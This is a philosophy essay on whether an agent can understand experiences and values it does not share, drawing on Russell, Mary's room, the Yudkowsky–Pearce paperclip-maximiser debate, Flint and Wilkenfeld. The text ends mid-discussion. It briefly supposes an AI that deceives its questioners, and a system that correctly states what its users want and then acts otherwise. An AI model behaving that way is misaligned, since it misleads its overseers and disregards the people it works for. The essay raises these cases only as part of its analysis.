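# Knowledge as correspondence and knowledge as acquaintance: whether an artificial agent can understand values it does not hold

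## Knowing about a mental state and having one

Philosophers distinguish knowing facts about a thing from knowing it firsthand. A person can learn a great deal about a mental state such as pain, grief or delight without ever experiencing it, and philosophers disagree about whether that person understands the state. The same disagreement arises over artificial agents, which might model human feelings and values in detail without sharing any of them.

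A rare inherited condition leaves some people unable to feel pain from birth. One of them could become a doctor who specialises in pain. She would know which nerve fibres carry the signal and which drugs block it. She could usually tell a kidney stone from a slipped disc by a patient's posture and choice of words, and she would predict who will need a second dose in the night. Her patients would do at least as well as anyone else's. What, if anything, would she fail to understand?

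On the predictive account, to understand something is to represent it accurately enough to predict and explain it, so the doctor understands pain as well as her colleagues do if she makes no mistakes about it that they avoid. On the acquaintance account, fully understanding an experience requires having had it, or one like it, so she is missing the phenomenal character of pain. This is what it is like for a subject to be in pain, and it is what brings her patients to the clinic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description* begins with the observation that people know their own pains better than they know the chemistry of their brains. The doctor, by contrast, knows the chemistry but has never felt pain.

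All her beliefs about pain are true, but that does not settle whether she understands it. According to *Understanding*, a chapter in *The Routledge Companion to Epistemology*, many philosophers of science think understanding involves more than having true beliefs. They disagree about what else it involves.

### Russell's distinction

The term "acquaintance" in this debate comes from Bertrand Russell. He distinguished knowledge by acquaintance from knowledge by description in a 1911 paper, reprinted in *Mysticism and Logic and Other Essays*, and again in a short introduction to philosophy a year later. A person has acquaintance, he wrote, with "anything of which we are directly aware", without relying on inference or knowledge of truths. His example was the colour of the table in front of him. He could learn truths about the colour, such as that it was brown or rather dark, but he would know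 the colour itself no better than when he first saw it. He thought that people are acquainted with their own desires, pleasures and pains in the same way, by introspection.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description* identifies two features of acquaintance. Acquaintance involves no judgement or concept, and it requires its object to exist. Kicking has the same requirement, since nobody can kick a ball that is not there, whereas people can hold beliefs about things that do not exist. The article also gives the example of someone in pain who becomes absorbed in a conversation, stops noticing the pain, and notices it again when the conversation ends. If the pain continued throughout, the person lost acquaintance with it and then regained it.

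Knowledge by description covers nearly everything else. A person knows a thing by description when she knows that exactly one thing is "the so-and-so". In Russell's example, only Bismarck, if anyone, was acquainted with Bismarck. A historian thinks of him under a description such as "the first Chancellor of the German Empire", and can still make true and well-supported judgements about him. Russell held that everyone knows physical objects and other people's minds only by description. So the doctor's colleagues, too, know a patient's pain only by description, although unlike the doctor they have had pains of their own.

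Russell's writings contain material for both sides on how much that difference matters. He held that every proposition a person can understand consists wholly of constituents with which that person is acquainted, and that without acquaintance with their own minds people could not even imagine the minds of others. That seems to count against the doctor's understanding pain. But she has had other states, including nausea and grief, and can combine these with some general concepts to form a description: the unpleasant state that tissue damage usually causes and that morphine relieves. By Russell's rules she can then think about pain, know that it exists and learn any number of truths about it. Proops (2014), in *Russellian Acquaintance Revisited*, argues that Russell wanted the distinction between acquaintance and description for this kind of purpose. The psychologist William James had seemed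 to hold that people can think only about things with which they are, or could be, acquainted, and Russell answered that descriptions let them think about other things too.

Proops also points out that philosophers sometimes confuse this contrast with another, between acquaintance with a thing and knowledge of truths about it. Russell took the second contrast from James, who took it from the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz and from John Grote, the Cambridge philosopher whose *Exploratio Philosophica* came out in 1865. Grote wrote of "knowledge of acquaintance" and "knowledge-about", and noted that German distinguishes them as *kennen* and *wissen*, and French as *connaître* and *savoir*. This older contrast fits the doctor best, because she knows a great many truths about pain but has no acquaintance with it. James thought that no teacher could supply the missing acquaintance, since words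 will not make a blind man guess what blue is like.

*Kennen* may not be a kind of knowledge at all. Farkas (2019), in *Objectual knowledge*, doubts that there is any knowledge of things distinct from knowledge of truths. If that is right, then either the doctor is ignorant of some truth about pain, which somebody should be able to identify, or she lacks an experience without lacking knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a fish or a worm might be acquainted with its pain and yet be incapable of any belief about it. Such an animal may well have what the doctor lacks, but it could not explain pain. So even on the acquaintance account, having the state can only be part of understanding it.

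### From a theory of truth to a definition of knowledge

The predictive account has its roots in the correspondence theory of truth, which says that a belief is true when it matches a fact. The theory has three elements: a truth-bearer, such as the doctor's belief that her patient is in pain; a truth-maker, here the patient's pain; and the correspondence between them. The theory explains only what makes a belief true. A doctor who guesses the right diagnosis has a true belief, but most philosophers would deny that she knows the diagnosis.

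In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and the founder of the discussion site LessWrong, took the theory much further. He wrote that the knowledge that matters to a powerful intelligence is accurate representation, which narrows down the possible states of the universe, and that modeling something well means being able to predict it efficiently. In this sense, knowledge as correspondence means having a representation that matches the world.

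Suppose, for example, that eight diagnoses are equally likely and a blood test rules out six of them. This cuts the number of possibilities by a factor of four, so the test provides log₂(8/2) = 2 bits of information. A scan that decides between the remaining two provides one more bit, and no uncertainty remains about which diagnosis is correct.

Now let the doctor's model of a patient be so good that it excludes every possible state of that patient except the actual one. If she then felt pain for the first time, she would have no further possibility to strike out, and by this measure she would learn nothing about the patient. The conclusion comes from the definition of knowledge, though, and the correspondence theory of truth does not entail that definition. Someone can agree that truth is a match with the facts and still hold that some knowledge does not consist in ruling things out. Or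 they can object to the set-up, and say that the doctor had left a possibility open all along, because she could not tell which of several conceivable feelings pain is. (Mary, the imaginary scientist who knows all the physics of colour but has never seen any, is the usual test of that objection.)

Believers in knowledge by acquaintance can also use the correspondence theory. The philosopher Richard Fumerton builds knowledge by acquaintance out of that theory's three elements. On his account, a person knows in this way that she is in pain when she is directly acquainted with the pain, with her thought that she is in pain, and with the correspondence between them. David Pearce, the British philosopher who was Yudkowsky's main opponent in 2013, also framed his view in terms of representation. In HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), which collects his side of the argument, he describes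 a fully faithful representation as one that captures first-person facts along with third-person ones. So Pearce and Yudkowsky both wanted a model that matches the world, but they disagreed about whether a mind can match the facts about agony without undergoing anything like it.

### Representing, predicting, feeling and holding

The examples so far have been mental states. Values add a difficulty, because people use "she understands that value" to mean at least four different things.

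Suppose a caterer who eats meat is planning a dinner for vegetarians. She represents their value, in that she knows they object to killing animals for food and could state the objection fairly. But she may still fail to predict what they will do, for example by serving a dessert set with gelatine and expecting them to eat it. Conversely, a supermarket's stock-control software may use past sales alone to forecast, to the carton, what vegetarians in the district will buy, without representing any objection to killing.

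Feeling the pull of a value is also different from holding it, because holding a value means being disposed to choose by it, whatever one feels at the time. A lapsed vegetarian may feel a pang at the sight of lamb in a butcher's window and buy it anyway. The guest who gave up meat thirty years ago no longer feels much temptation or disgust at the butcher's, but he still holds the value because he still chooses by it and never buys meat.

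The pain doctor represents her patients' wish to be rid of pain and predicts what they will do about it, but she has never felt that wish herself. She still values the relief of pain, and gets up at three in the morning to act on that value. Her case shows that concern does not require acquaintance with that particular state, at least in someone who has suffered in other ways. We can't draw conclusions from it about an agent that has never suffered at all and has no concern to begin with.

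### The paperclip maximiser

Yudkowsky and Pearce argued about an agent of that sort. An optimiser is an agent that picks the actions it expects to bring about most of some target, and the paperclip maximiser is an imagined optimiser whose only target is the number of paperclips. The exchange took place in the comments under crazy88's co-written *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), a LessWrong guide to the theory of rational choice, which explains the arithmetic behind such agents. One lists the possible outcomes of an action, gives each a number for how much the agent prefers it, multiplies each number by the probability of the outcome, and adds up the results. For the paperclip maximiser the number is simply a count of paperclips:

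expected paperclips of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action × paperclips in that outcome)

An example from the guide shows how much this differs from ordinary human preference. A person with no money is offered a choice between a certain million dollars and an even chance of three million or nothing. If she values having nothing at 0, one million at 1,000 and three million at 1,500, the certain million scores 1,000 and the gamble averages 750, so she sensibly takes the million. Offered the same choice in paperclips, the maximiser takes the gamble, because it values every paperclip equally and the gamble averages 1.5 million of them.

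The design combines a model of which actions lead to which outcomes with a rule that selects the action leading to the most paperclips. Human happiness and misery are not part of the rule, but the model can include them in as much detail as is useful, because people's feelings affect what they do, which affects the supply of paperclips.

The guide illustrates rational choice under ignorance with Jane, who is choosing between hamburger and monkfish. Pearce joined the discussion by objecting that Jane could not be ideally rational if she ignored the cow's much stronger preference. The debate then turned to whether a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could know what suffering is and still pursue its goal. Yudkowsky said it could know everything there is to know about suffering. Pearce replied that an agent unmoved by agony has not understood agony, and that understanding is richer than "mere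 formal modelling and prediction".

Can an agent that neither feels human happiness and suffering nor cares about them still understand them completely? If not, would supplying what is missing improve the agent's predictions or change what it wants?

### What could count as evidence

The disagreement was partly about the word "understanding". One commenter remarked that if the word includes suffering along with the sufferer, the two sides disagree only about what to call the thing. But agreeing on a definition would not settle questions about how minds work, such as whether an agent without an experience makes mistakes that an agent with it avoids, or whether having the experience changes an agent's choices.

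Philosophers can work out by argument which combinations are coherent and what accepting each one commits someone to, but estimating how often the doctor would go wrong requires data. Psychologists can ask people to judge an experience they have never had, then compare their answers with reports from people who have had it. Large errors would show that human beings need acquaintance to predict well, but not that every possible predictor does, since people may be bad at using the descriptions they have.

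Some people's feelings and concerns are separated in unusual ways, which is relevant to the question of motive. If someone can feel pain and not mind it, or know perfectly well that another person is suffering and not care, then knowing, feeling and holding are separable in at least one kind of mind. Pearce could still answer that such people don't fully grasp suffering, and the evidence has to be detailed enough to test that answer.

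Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of human writing to produce text, are the closest equivalent to the doctor that anyone can test in large numbers. If a model accurately predicts what people report about grief or pain, then much can be learned about those states from description. But nobody has an agreed method for finding out whether a model has experiences of its own. And the people who wrote the training text had the experiences, so a high score may show only that the model can draw on their acquaintance with grief or pain, much as the doctor relies on her patients' accounts of what hurts.

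An AI system's behavior can help distinguish representing a value from holding it. If the records of a task show that a system correctly stated what its users wanted and then did something else, it represented their wishes, but those wishes did not guide its choice. The records don't show whether a system that felt moved by those wishes would have acted differently.

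## Understanding as accurate prediction

Yudkowsky's argument that a paperclip maximiser could understand human happiness completely without ever being happy has four steps.

1. Knowledge is accurate representation, which narrows down the possible states of the universe and allows efficient prediction.
2. A mind that runs on pleasure and pain consists of parts. Another agent can model those parts and their interactions without having the same design itself.
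3. An agent with a good enough model will meet no later surprise. It already knows how much a person wants to be happy, what he will do about it, and why he writes papers on how happiness defies description.
4. If nothing could surprise the agent, it has no possibilities left to rule out, and so there is nothing left for it to understand.

Pearce rejected the definition in step 1. Yudkowsky allowed that someone could define knowledge more strictly, though he found the stricter definition odd. He was mainly concerned with what an agent would learn as it became more powerful. Such an agent improves its predictions by Bayesian updating, which means shifting probability towards the hypotheses that best predicted the evidence. This process doesn't force the agent to rebuild itself so that other people's feelings govern what it does. It can run a sandboxed simulation, a model of another mind whose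 states do not steer the agent's own choices. So even if a richer kind of understanding exists, Pearce can't assume that a clever enough maximiser would discover it.

Step 2 is easier to accept. Yudkowsky used himself as an example: he has no drive to make paperclips, but he can still work out what an agent with that drive would do. Similarly, an angler can often predict which mayfly a trout will take without ever having wanted to eat one.

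The weakest point is the move from "no surprises" to "nothing left to understand". A surprise requires an observation, and two hypotheses can lead an agent to expect all the same observations. One commenter asked whether knowing that a stimulus produces a response would be enough to know that pain hurts. An agent might predict an injured crab's every movement, and so never be surprised, but still be unsure whether the crab suffers. Yudkowsky has more to say about human beings, because the model he imagines includes the brain machinery that makes people talk about how much pain hurts. Anyone who thinks a complete description of that machinery would still leave out the hurting will accept only the first three steps.

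### The symmetry argument

Yudkowsky also applied Pearce's standard to human beings, using the example of a paperclip maximiser whose feelings compel it to make paperclips as agony compels people to seek relief. If knowing what happiness feels like requires being moved by it, then knowing what this creature feels requires wanting to make paperclips above all else. No human wants that, so by Pearce's standard no human knows what the creature feels, however well they can predict it.

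Pearce could accept this. He already held that people don't understand the minds of bats, because they don't know what echolocation is like. He also doubted that anything could matter to a creature except through hedonic tone, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of its experiences. If he is right, a maximiser that finds paperclips thrilling feels ordinary bliss with an unusual cause, and people are acquainted with bliss.

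The original paperclip maximiser has no feelings for people to be acquainted with, so they could understand it entirely by description, while it would still lack acquaintance with them. Pearce made this point when he claimed that highly social beings understand "Mr Clippy" better than Mr Clippy understands them. A commenter answered with a story about a Clippy who is useless with machinery and works as a village's resident psychotherapist and life coach. In return for his advice, the villagers bend wire into paperclips by hand. He seems to understand the villagers very well, at least by any test they would apply to a human therapist.

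The symmetry argument works best against the claim that knowing a feeling means obeying it. It is weaker against the milder view that one must have had the feeling at some time to know it. A man who has recovered from a compulsion to count paving stones may remember exactly what it was like without counting any.

### Why something seems to be missing

Many people who follow the argument will still feel that the maximiser doesn't truly know happiness. Yudkowsky proposed that this is because a human brain's model of itself contains elements that the person cannot see into, which are really coded instructions to want or experience certain things. Much as a programmer can use a compiled routine without access to its source code, a person finds happiness simple and compelling without seeing the mechanism behind it.

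When he tries to imagine the maximiser, he leaves that element out because the maximiser doesn't have it. But his memory of the element at work is also his whole idea of what "knowing happiness" is like, so he pictures an agent that doesn't know happiness, even if he first assumed that it knows everything. Yudkowsky thought the same limitation prevents people from imagining any arrangement of atoms that seems to add up to a feeling, and that this is why philosophers write about the hard problem of consciousness, the problem of why physical processes come with experience at all.

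If the explanation is correct, the feeling that something is missing is poor evidence that the maximiser lacks knowledge, since people would have the feeling either way. Something could still be missing, just as there could still be a cat behind a door after someone learns that the miaowing comes from a recording. Yudkowsky asked readers who doubted the details to agree at least that, as long as they don't know why happiness feels so compelling, they shouldn't be confident that an explanation of this kind is wrong. That is fair, but their ignorance is also a reason not to be confident that it is right.

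### Measuring what a model supplies

Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) treated perceptual knowledge as an internal state produced by information, with content that corresponds to that information. Information theory can also measure the information a model provides when it makes some possibilities less likely without ruling them out.

Let X be what someone wants to predict and M the forecast that a model gives. The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits before anyone sees the forecast, and H(X|M) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information between them:

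I(X;M) = H(X) − H(X|M)

For example, a hospital menu offers eight dinners, and the kitchen has no idea which one a patient will order. Eight equally likely options make log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. A model that has the patient's records gives a probability of 0.9 to dry toast and divides the other 0.1 equally among the remaining seven dishes. The uncertainty left over is

H(X|M) = −0.9 × log₂(0.9) − 0.1 × log₂(0.1/7) ≈ 0.14 + 0.61 = 0.75 bits

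so the model has supplied about 2.25 of the 3 bits. (This assumes that its forecasts for other patients are equally sharp, with different favourites, and that the favourite really does come up nine times in ten. If it came up only six times in ten, about 2.1 bits would remain and the model would be supplying 0.9.)

Could feeling what the patient feels supply any of the last 0.75 bits? Let a second predictor have the same forecast and also undergo the patient's exact state, nausea included. If E stands for that experience, the most it can add is

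I(X;E|M) = H(X|M) − H(X|M,E) ≤ 0.75 bits

How much sharing the patient's experience improves the forecast depends on why the forecast is uncertain. If the records understate his nausea, feeling it once would convince anybody that he will not eat even toast. That would improve the forecast, but a nurse's note of how often he had been sick might improve it too. If he is indifferent between toast and soup and will name whichever he reads first, sharing his indifference would not help.

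By this measure, a feeling is a source of information like any other, and a sufficiently good description could replace it. Defenders of the acquaintance account can object that no description is good enough in practice, which is an empirical claim. They can also object to the choice of X. If X is what the patient's nausea feels like instead of what he orders for dinner, an agent might predict every order and remain uncertain about X. The formula applies to either choice, but it does not determine which one someone must know about to understand the patient.

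Mutual information also does not measure efficiency, although Yudkowsky's definition mentions efficient prediction. Someone who has been seasick can guess in a second that the patient won't want the fish pie, whereas a predictor without that experience might have to model digestion in detail to reach the same answer. Feeling could therefore help a predictor that is short of time, even if it added no information beyond what was already in the records.

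### Flint's search for a physical definition

Alex Flint, an independent researcher on AI alignment, ran into the same limitation when he tried to define knowledge in terms of physics. He wanted to find out what an AI system knows by examining its insides, because a deceptive system might not answer questions truthfully. For example, he might switch off his robot vacuum cleaner if it had built a sophisticated model of human psychology, but he would be less concerned if it had only recorded videos of people.

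In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Flint (2021) imagined a closed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside. Flint asked what would have to be physically true for knowledge to be accumulating in a particular region of the container, tried four answers, and found counterexamples to all of them.

Knowledge doesn't require resemblance, which was the first idea he considered. As a ship's crew draws a chart, the marks on the paper look more and more like the coast, but a computer can store the same chart as zeros and ones that look nothing like a coast.

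Measuring knowledge by mutual information works for the computer. If we repeatedly place an object at different positions in the container and let a computer find it with a camera, the state of the computer's memory will vary with the object's position, whatever code the computer uses. But the light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's case and displaces some electrons, so in principle the case carries information about the object too. A rock orbiting the Earth picks up information about human affairs in the same way. The measure also fails for self-knowledge. Every object has perfect mutual information with itself, so by this measure a rock has complete self-knowledge, and a computer that maps its own processor with an electron microscope learns nothing.

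A commenter called duck_master was happy to say that the rock contains knowledge of human affairs, since somebody who could examine its quantum state for long enough would be able to read them off. Another commenter asked how knowledge could then ever be absent. (The answer was that a rock can still lack knowledge of any particular fact to which it bears no relation.)

A better reply to Flint is that the case may carry much less information than he supposed, because so many other things disturb its electrons. One commenter borrowed an example from cryptography. Let A be one bit of a message, let B be a coin toss recorded as 0 or 1, and let C be 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Someone who sees only C learns nothing about A, so I(A;C) = 0, but someone who also knows B can work out A exactly. The electrons in the case are like C, and the stray light and heat are like B.

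Flint's own remedy was to count only information in what he called a digital abstraction layer. Such a layer groups the microscopic states of a system so that knowing the present group is enough to predict the next one. A computer memory cell can hold its electrons in a vast number of arrangements, but engineers have designed it so that only two groups matter, "high" and "low". DNA has four groups, the bases A, C, G and T, which gives two bits per base. Rocks and computer cases have no such layer, so Flint could exclude them. He could also say that the computer with the microscope was learning about itself, because its digital memory was gaining information about its physical make-up.

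The counterexample this time was a video recorder. If it keeps every frame, it holds at least as much information about a scene as a machine that watches the scene, builds a model and discards the footage. A model computed from recordings, without new observations, never contains more information about the scene than the recordings did. If understanding were measured by the amount of information held, a psychologist who turned a thousand hours of interviews with widows into a theory of grief would have gained no understanding and probably lost a great deal.

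That is a serious objection to defining knowledge only as the narrowing down of possibilities. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's full definition, because the recorder can't predict anything efficiently. Flint doubted that adding prediction would help, since a chemistry textbook contains knowledge but makes no predictions itself. If the textbook counts because a reader could use it to make predictions, then a rock might count too, for a reader intelligent enough to derive chemistry from it. This problem matters for working out what a rock or a textbook contains. But a paperclip maximiser makes predictions without an outside reader, so we can ask what it can predict.

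### Knowledge and action

In a later post from the same series, *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint tried to define knowledge by its effects on what an agent does. He described a computer that has only enough power to send one message to a satellite. At the start, it has a fair chance of success wherever the satellite is. As it gathers observations, it settles on one position, so just before transmitting it will do very well if the satellite is there and very badly if it is not. Similarly, learning to use a search engine makes a newcomer to the modern world much more capable, but only if search engines give accurate results.

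Flint turned this into a test. A computer drives a go-kart towards a right-hand bend, and at the last moment the experimenter replaces it with a left-hand one. A computer that has been watching the road and planning its turn will do worse than if it had approached a left-hand bend from the start, and how much worse it does indicates how much it had learned about the road. A cruder kart, which drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects itself, performs the same in both cases. Attaching a video recorder to the cruder kart doesn't change how it drives, so by this test the recorder adds no knowledge.

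The test fails for a ship whose crew draws an accurate chart and then drowns in a storm. Nobody ever acts on the chart, but Flint thought it strange to deny that there was knowledge aboard. One commenter replied that people think of the chart as knowledge because they expect charts to be legible to somebody. Another pointed out that if the sunken chart counts because someone could have boarded the ship and read it, then the go-kart's recorder should count too, because someone could play back the recordings. That commenter thought the difference was how much computation it takes to get from the record to a better decision. A navigator can steer by a chart almost at once, but would first have to work through 10,000 hours of video of the coastline.

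Attempts to measure that difference had problems. Chloe Thompson proposed measuring how much access to the map shortens the shortest program that produces an object's coordinates. She soon noticed that a short program may take a very long time to run, so its length does not show how usable the map is. When duck_master suggested that usable knowledge is knowledge in a sufficiently simple form, Flint gave the counterexample of a piece of wood on which someone has carved the moon's position night after night. The carvings are simpler than a textbook of Newtonian mechanics, but anyone who wanted to do something new would learn more from the textbook.

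Flint finished the series without defining knowledge. He concluded that information is necessary but not sufficient for knowledge, and that what is missing has something to do with being useful for a variety of goals.

### Wilkenfeld's proposal

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld had already built an account of understanding around usefulness in *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013). He started from two observations. Understanding a thing has something to do with being able to manipulate it, and understanding is mental, so the relevant manipulation must take place in the mind. Many philosophers think understanding requires a step beyond believing a fact, and they call that step "grasping". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* lists Wilkenfeld's proposal among the accounts of grasping.

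Kelp (2015) quotes the definition in full in *Understanding Phenomena*. In a given context, a thinker understands an object if she has a mental representation of it that she could modify slightly to produce another representation of the same object that lets her make effective inferences about it or manipulate it. "Effective" depends on the context. A child may understand the geography of Scotland by the standards of her primary school but not by those of a committee hiring a geography professor. The object can also be a person. In this sense, a husband understands his wife if he can use his picture of her to explain what she has done and to work out what she would do in situations that have not come up.

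This definition repairs several of the faults that Flint found. A video recorder has no representation that it could adjust to fit a new case. The ship's navigator did have one, and it makes no difference that he drowned before he could use it, because the definition concerns what a thinker could do. The textbook has no mind, so it understands nothing, though it may help a reader to understand a lot. The definition also explains what is wrong with the supermarket's stock-control software. The software has no representation of vegetarians' objections, so it couldn't work out how they would react to a new yoghurt containing gelatine.

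Kelp raises two objections. In one, a woman invents a detailed story in which Indian elephants descend from pygmy elephants that lived at the bottom of the Indian Ocean. She can correct small errors in the story and draw any number of inferences from it, but she doesn't understand how elephants evolved. Kelp adds that she still wouldn't understand this if her story happened to be true. So understanding requires more than an accurate representation.

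Mutual information gives the right result here. The woman would have told the same story however elephants had evolved, so her story carries no information about how they actually did. The video recorder has the information, since its contents depend closely on what happened, but it cannot use it. A predictive account that requires both information and the ability to use it can therefore exclude both the woman and the recorder.

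Kelp's other case is a being who knows everything but is completely passive. It never draws inferences, because it has neither the need nor the ability. Kelp thinks it would still understand everything. If so, understanding doesn't require manipulation. People's intuitions about such a being may well differ. In any case, a paperclip maximiser is not passive, because it has to work out the consequences of actions that nobody has taken yet.

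Philosophers who agree with Wilkenfeld about usefulness disagree about accuracy. He later proposed that accuracy and intelligibility are separate ways in which one person can understand something better than another. Søndergaard (2023), in *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests*, argues that usability is enough, and that accuracy is valuable because accurate representations tend to be more usable. If so, how well the maximiser understands people depends on who is asking and why. Someone who wants to know whether it can manipulate them will judge it by different tasks from someone who wants a confidant.

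In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), Wilkenfeld revised his account in a way that bears on the problem of the data recorder. He proposes that one person understands something better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. He describes a fellow student who memorised an entire logic proof so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. If the student had forgotten one line, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers only the main idea and some general techniques, and can reconstruct the rest. Wilkenfeld takes his measure of compression from statistics. It is the length of a general hypothesis plus the length of the data when described with the help of that hypothesis. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 take a million bits to store one by one, but a single sentence is enough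 to reproduce them all.

On this version, two agents can predict equally well while one understands better, even if experience plays no part in the difference. An optimiser with unlimited memory might predict how mourners behave by looking up each case in an enormous table. If a short theory of grief gave the same answers, an agent with the theory would understand grief better than the agent with the table. However, Wilkenfeld was writing about people, who find compression useful because their memories are small. An optimiser may need compression less, and it is not obvious that it would miss anything important without it.

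Experience can still help people reach answers in these accounts. Søndergaard notes that people sometimes understand others by imagining themselves in the same circumstances and seeing what they would decide, and sometimes by reasoning from a theory. He thinks understanding depends on getting the right result. If he expected his wife to be pleased that he had reorganised the kitchen and she was angry, he did not understand her, whichever method he had used.

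Wilkenfeld gives the example of coming home late and saying that a meeting ran long. His six-year-old daughter understands why he is late, but his spouse understands it better. She has been stuck in meetings too, so she can work out how they come to overrun and how he probably felt. By Wilkenfeld's definition, though, her experience counts only for the information it enables her to generate. If the daughter could learn to draw all the same conclusions from being told about meetings, she would understand just as well as his spouse does. Philosophers such as David Bourget, who argues against inferential accounts of grasping, would not accept this result.

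## Understanding as having the experience

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a woman who knows about colour only what others have taught her, much as Wilkenfeld's daughter knows about meetings.

Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. By watching lectures on a black-and-white television, she has learned all the physics of light and physiology of colour vision, including what happens in the eyes and brain of someone looking at a ripe tomato. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. It seems obvious that she learns something, namely what it is like to see red.

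Jackson used the story to argue against physicalism, the view that all facts are physical. Mary already knew the physical facts about colour vision, so if she learned a further fact outside the room, some facts are not physical. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, Jackson changed his mind in the late 1990s and now defends physicalism. But philosophers who reject his original conclusion still have to say what, if anything, Mary gains when she sees the tomato. The case of the doctor who has never felt pain raises the same question. In *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, Hedda Hassel Mørch describes a version of Mary who is much like the doctor, a scientist born unable to feel pain who works out a cure, takes it, and then burns her hand.

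Knut Nordby, a real vision scientist who could see no colours at all, was in roughly Mary's position. He wrote that for all his theoretical knowledge "nothing of this can help me to understand the true nature of colours". Studies of what blind people know about colour are a better test than one man's opinion of his own understanding.

### What Mary gains

If Mary learns a new fact, it is presumably that seeing red is like *this*. She must then have left a possibility open in her room, as the doctor may have done about pain. This answer takes her surprise at face value, but it makes it hard to say what effect the new fact has. Jackson held in 1982 that the felt qualities of experience have no effects on the physical world. If so, the look of red did not make Mary gasp. Nobody could use such a fact to predict what anyone will do, so a defender of the acquaintance account who relies on it concedes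 that a paperclip maximiser could predict people perfectly well without it. If felt qualities instead have effects of their own, the physical explanation of Mary's gasp would have a gap, and nobody has found one.

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis denied that Mary learns any fact. On their ability hypothesis she acquires know-how, much as a child does who finally learns to whistle. She can now recognise red by looking, remember it and imagine it. Lewis also mentioned an ability to predict one's own behaviour by imagining a situation. His example was that someone who knows the taste of Vegemite can easily say whether he would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. This suits the predictive account, because there is often another way to make the same prediction. (Anyone who watched his face during the first helping could probably do it too.)

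Critics answer that someone could have the abilities without the knowledge. Atiq (2021), in *Acquaintance, knowledge, and value*, points to blindsight, a condition in which people take in visual information, including information about wavelength, without consciously seeing. If Mary could learn to pick out red things this way, she would recognise red without knowing what it looks like. Lewis could reply that she would still be unable to imagine it. But Atiq adds that Mary might have been able to imagine red all along without ever doing so. Lewis would then have to say that she knew what red was like before she had seen or pictured anything red, which is hard to believe.

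Brian Loar and David Papineau thought that Mary learns to think about an old fact in a new way. John Perry, who defended a similar view, showed how much difference this can make with an example. He is following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper who is making a mess, when he notices that the torn bag is in his own trolley. He stops because he now thinks "I am making a mess". An announcement that John Perry was making a mess would have been about the same mess, but it would not have stopped him if he had forgotten his own name. Similarly, Mary had read about a brain state and can now think about it by being in it. Papineau proposed that her new concept of red contains a copy of the experience, which would explain why she couldn't form it in her room and why the fact seems new to her.

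Grzankowski and Tye (2019), in *What acquaintance teaches*, object that concepts are too easy to acquire. People borrow them from one another, and many talk about quasars with little idea of what a quasar is. Mary could borrow a word for the experience of red from people who have had it and still not know what it is like. Nida-Rümelin and O Conaill (2019), in *Notes to Qualia*, mention the philosopher Derek Ball's argument that she could have the concept even without a community of speakers to borrow it from.

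In *Introspective Knowledge by Acquaintance*, Anna Giustina distinguishes a concept of pain based on what pain does, which anyone can learn, from one based on how it feels, which only people who have felt pain can have. She would not accept that learning the word from others is enough to have the second concept. This distinction may save the claim that Mary lacked a concept. But if she lacked it only because she had never had the experience, then her lack of the experience seems more basic than her lack of the concept.

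Earl Conee and Michael Tye concluded that Mary becomes acquainted with red, and that this acquaintance is a kind of knowledge distinct from knowing truths. Physicalists can agree, because Mary can become acquainted with red without learning a non-physical fact. Grzankowski and Tye add that to know what seeing red is like, Mary must also know a correct answer to the question "what is it like?", and that this knowledge must be connected in the right way to her acquaintance with red.

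Giustina thinks that attending to a feeling is already a way of knowing it. She imagines conscious creatures that can attend to their feelings but can't form beliefs. She argues that if one of them has had a certain sensation and another has not, the first knows something the second doesn't, and that what it knows can't be a truth, because neither can know any truths.

Giustina explains the difference in terms that Yudkowsky could accept, using Dretske's idea that information excludes possibilities. If someone texts you that your kitchen window has been smashed, you learn only that, whereas a photograph also shows which part of the glass is gone. Giustina compares beliefs about a feeling to the text message, and acquaintance with it to the photograph. But the comparison doesn't show that a description must always carry less information than acquaintance. A phone sends a photograph as a long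 string of numbers, and those numbers exclude as many possibilities as the picture does. Giustina needs a separate reason to think that no description of a feeling could be long enough.

She supports this with a dilemma. Suppose someone describes an unfamiliar sensation as unpleasant and rather like an itch, but without the urge to scratch. Either the description lets a listener imagine the sensation, in which case the listener has become acquainted with it, or it doesn't, and the listener still doesn't know how it feels. A defender of the predictive account could agree with all of this and ask which predictions the listener will get wrong.

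Illusionists deny that Mary gains what she seems to gain. They think introspection gives people a misleading picture of what their brains are doing, and that the indescribable quality of red is part of that picture. Yudkowsky gives the same type of explanation for why happiness seems to defy description. Daniel Dennett argued that people also underestimate what Mary would know. He suggested that if her captors tried to fool her by making a blue banana her first coloured object, she would notice the trick because she would know exactly how blue and yellow things affect her.

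One objection is that even an illusion of redness is something Mary did not have in her room. Illusionists can reply that the illusion is her disposition to believe and say certain things, all of which she could have predicted. Mørch accepts that this position is coherent, but she thinks people should trust appearances unless they have an independent reason not to, because dismissing them freely would lead people to doubt that the outside world exists. A detailed account of how introspection creates the illusion might be enough reason, but illusionists have so far only sketched one.

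Lewis, Loar and Conee disagreed about what Mary gains, but none of them thought that she rules out a way the world might have been. So if she understands colour better after seeing the tomato, understanding involves more than knowing which possibility is actual.

### Believing a fact and grasping it

In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, Bourget (2015) argues that people, like Mary, often know a fact without grasping it. His main example is Jane, who has smoked for over fifteen years and knows all about the dangers. She gives up for good when a colleague who also smokes learns that he has lung cancer. Jane already knew the risk from data on millions of smokers, so one more case gave her no reason to revise her estimate. Bourget concludes that she came to grasp something she already believed.

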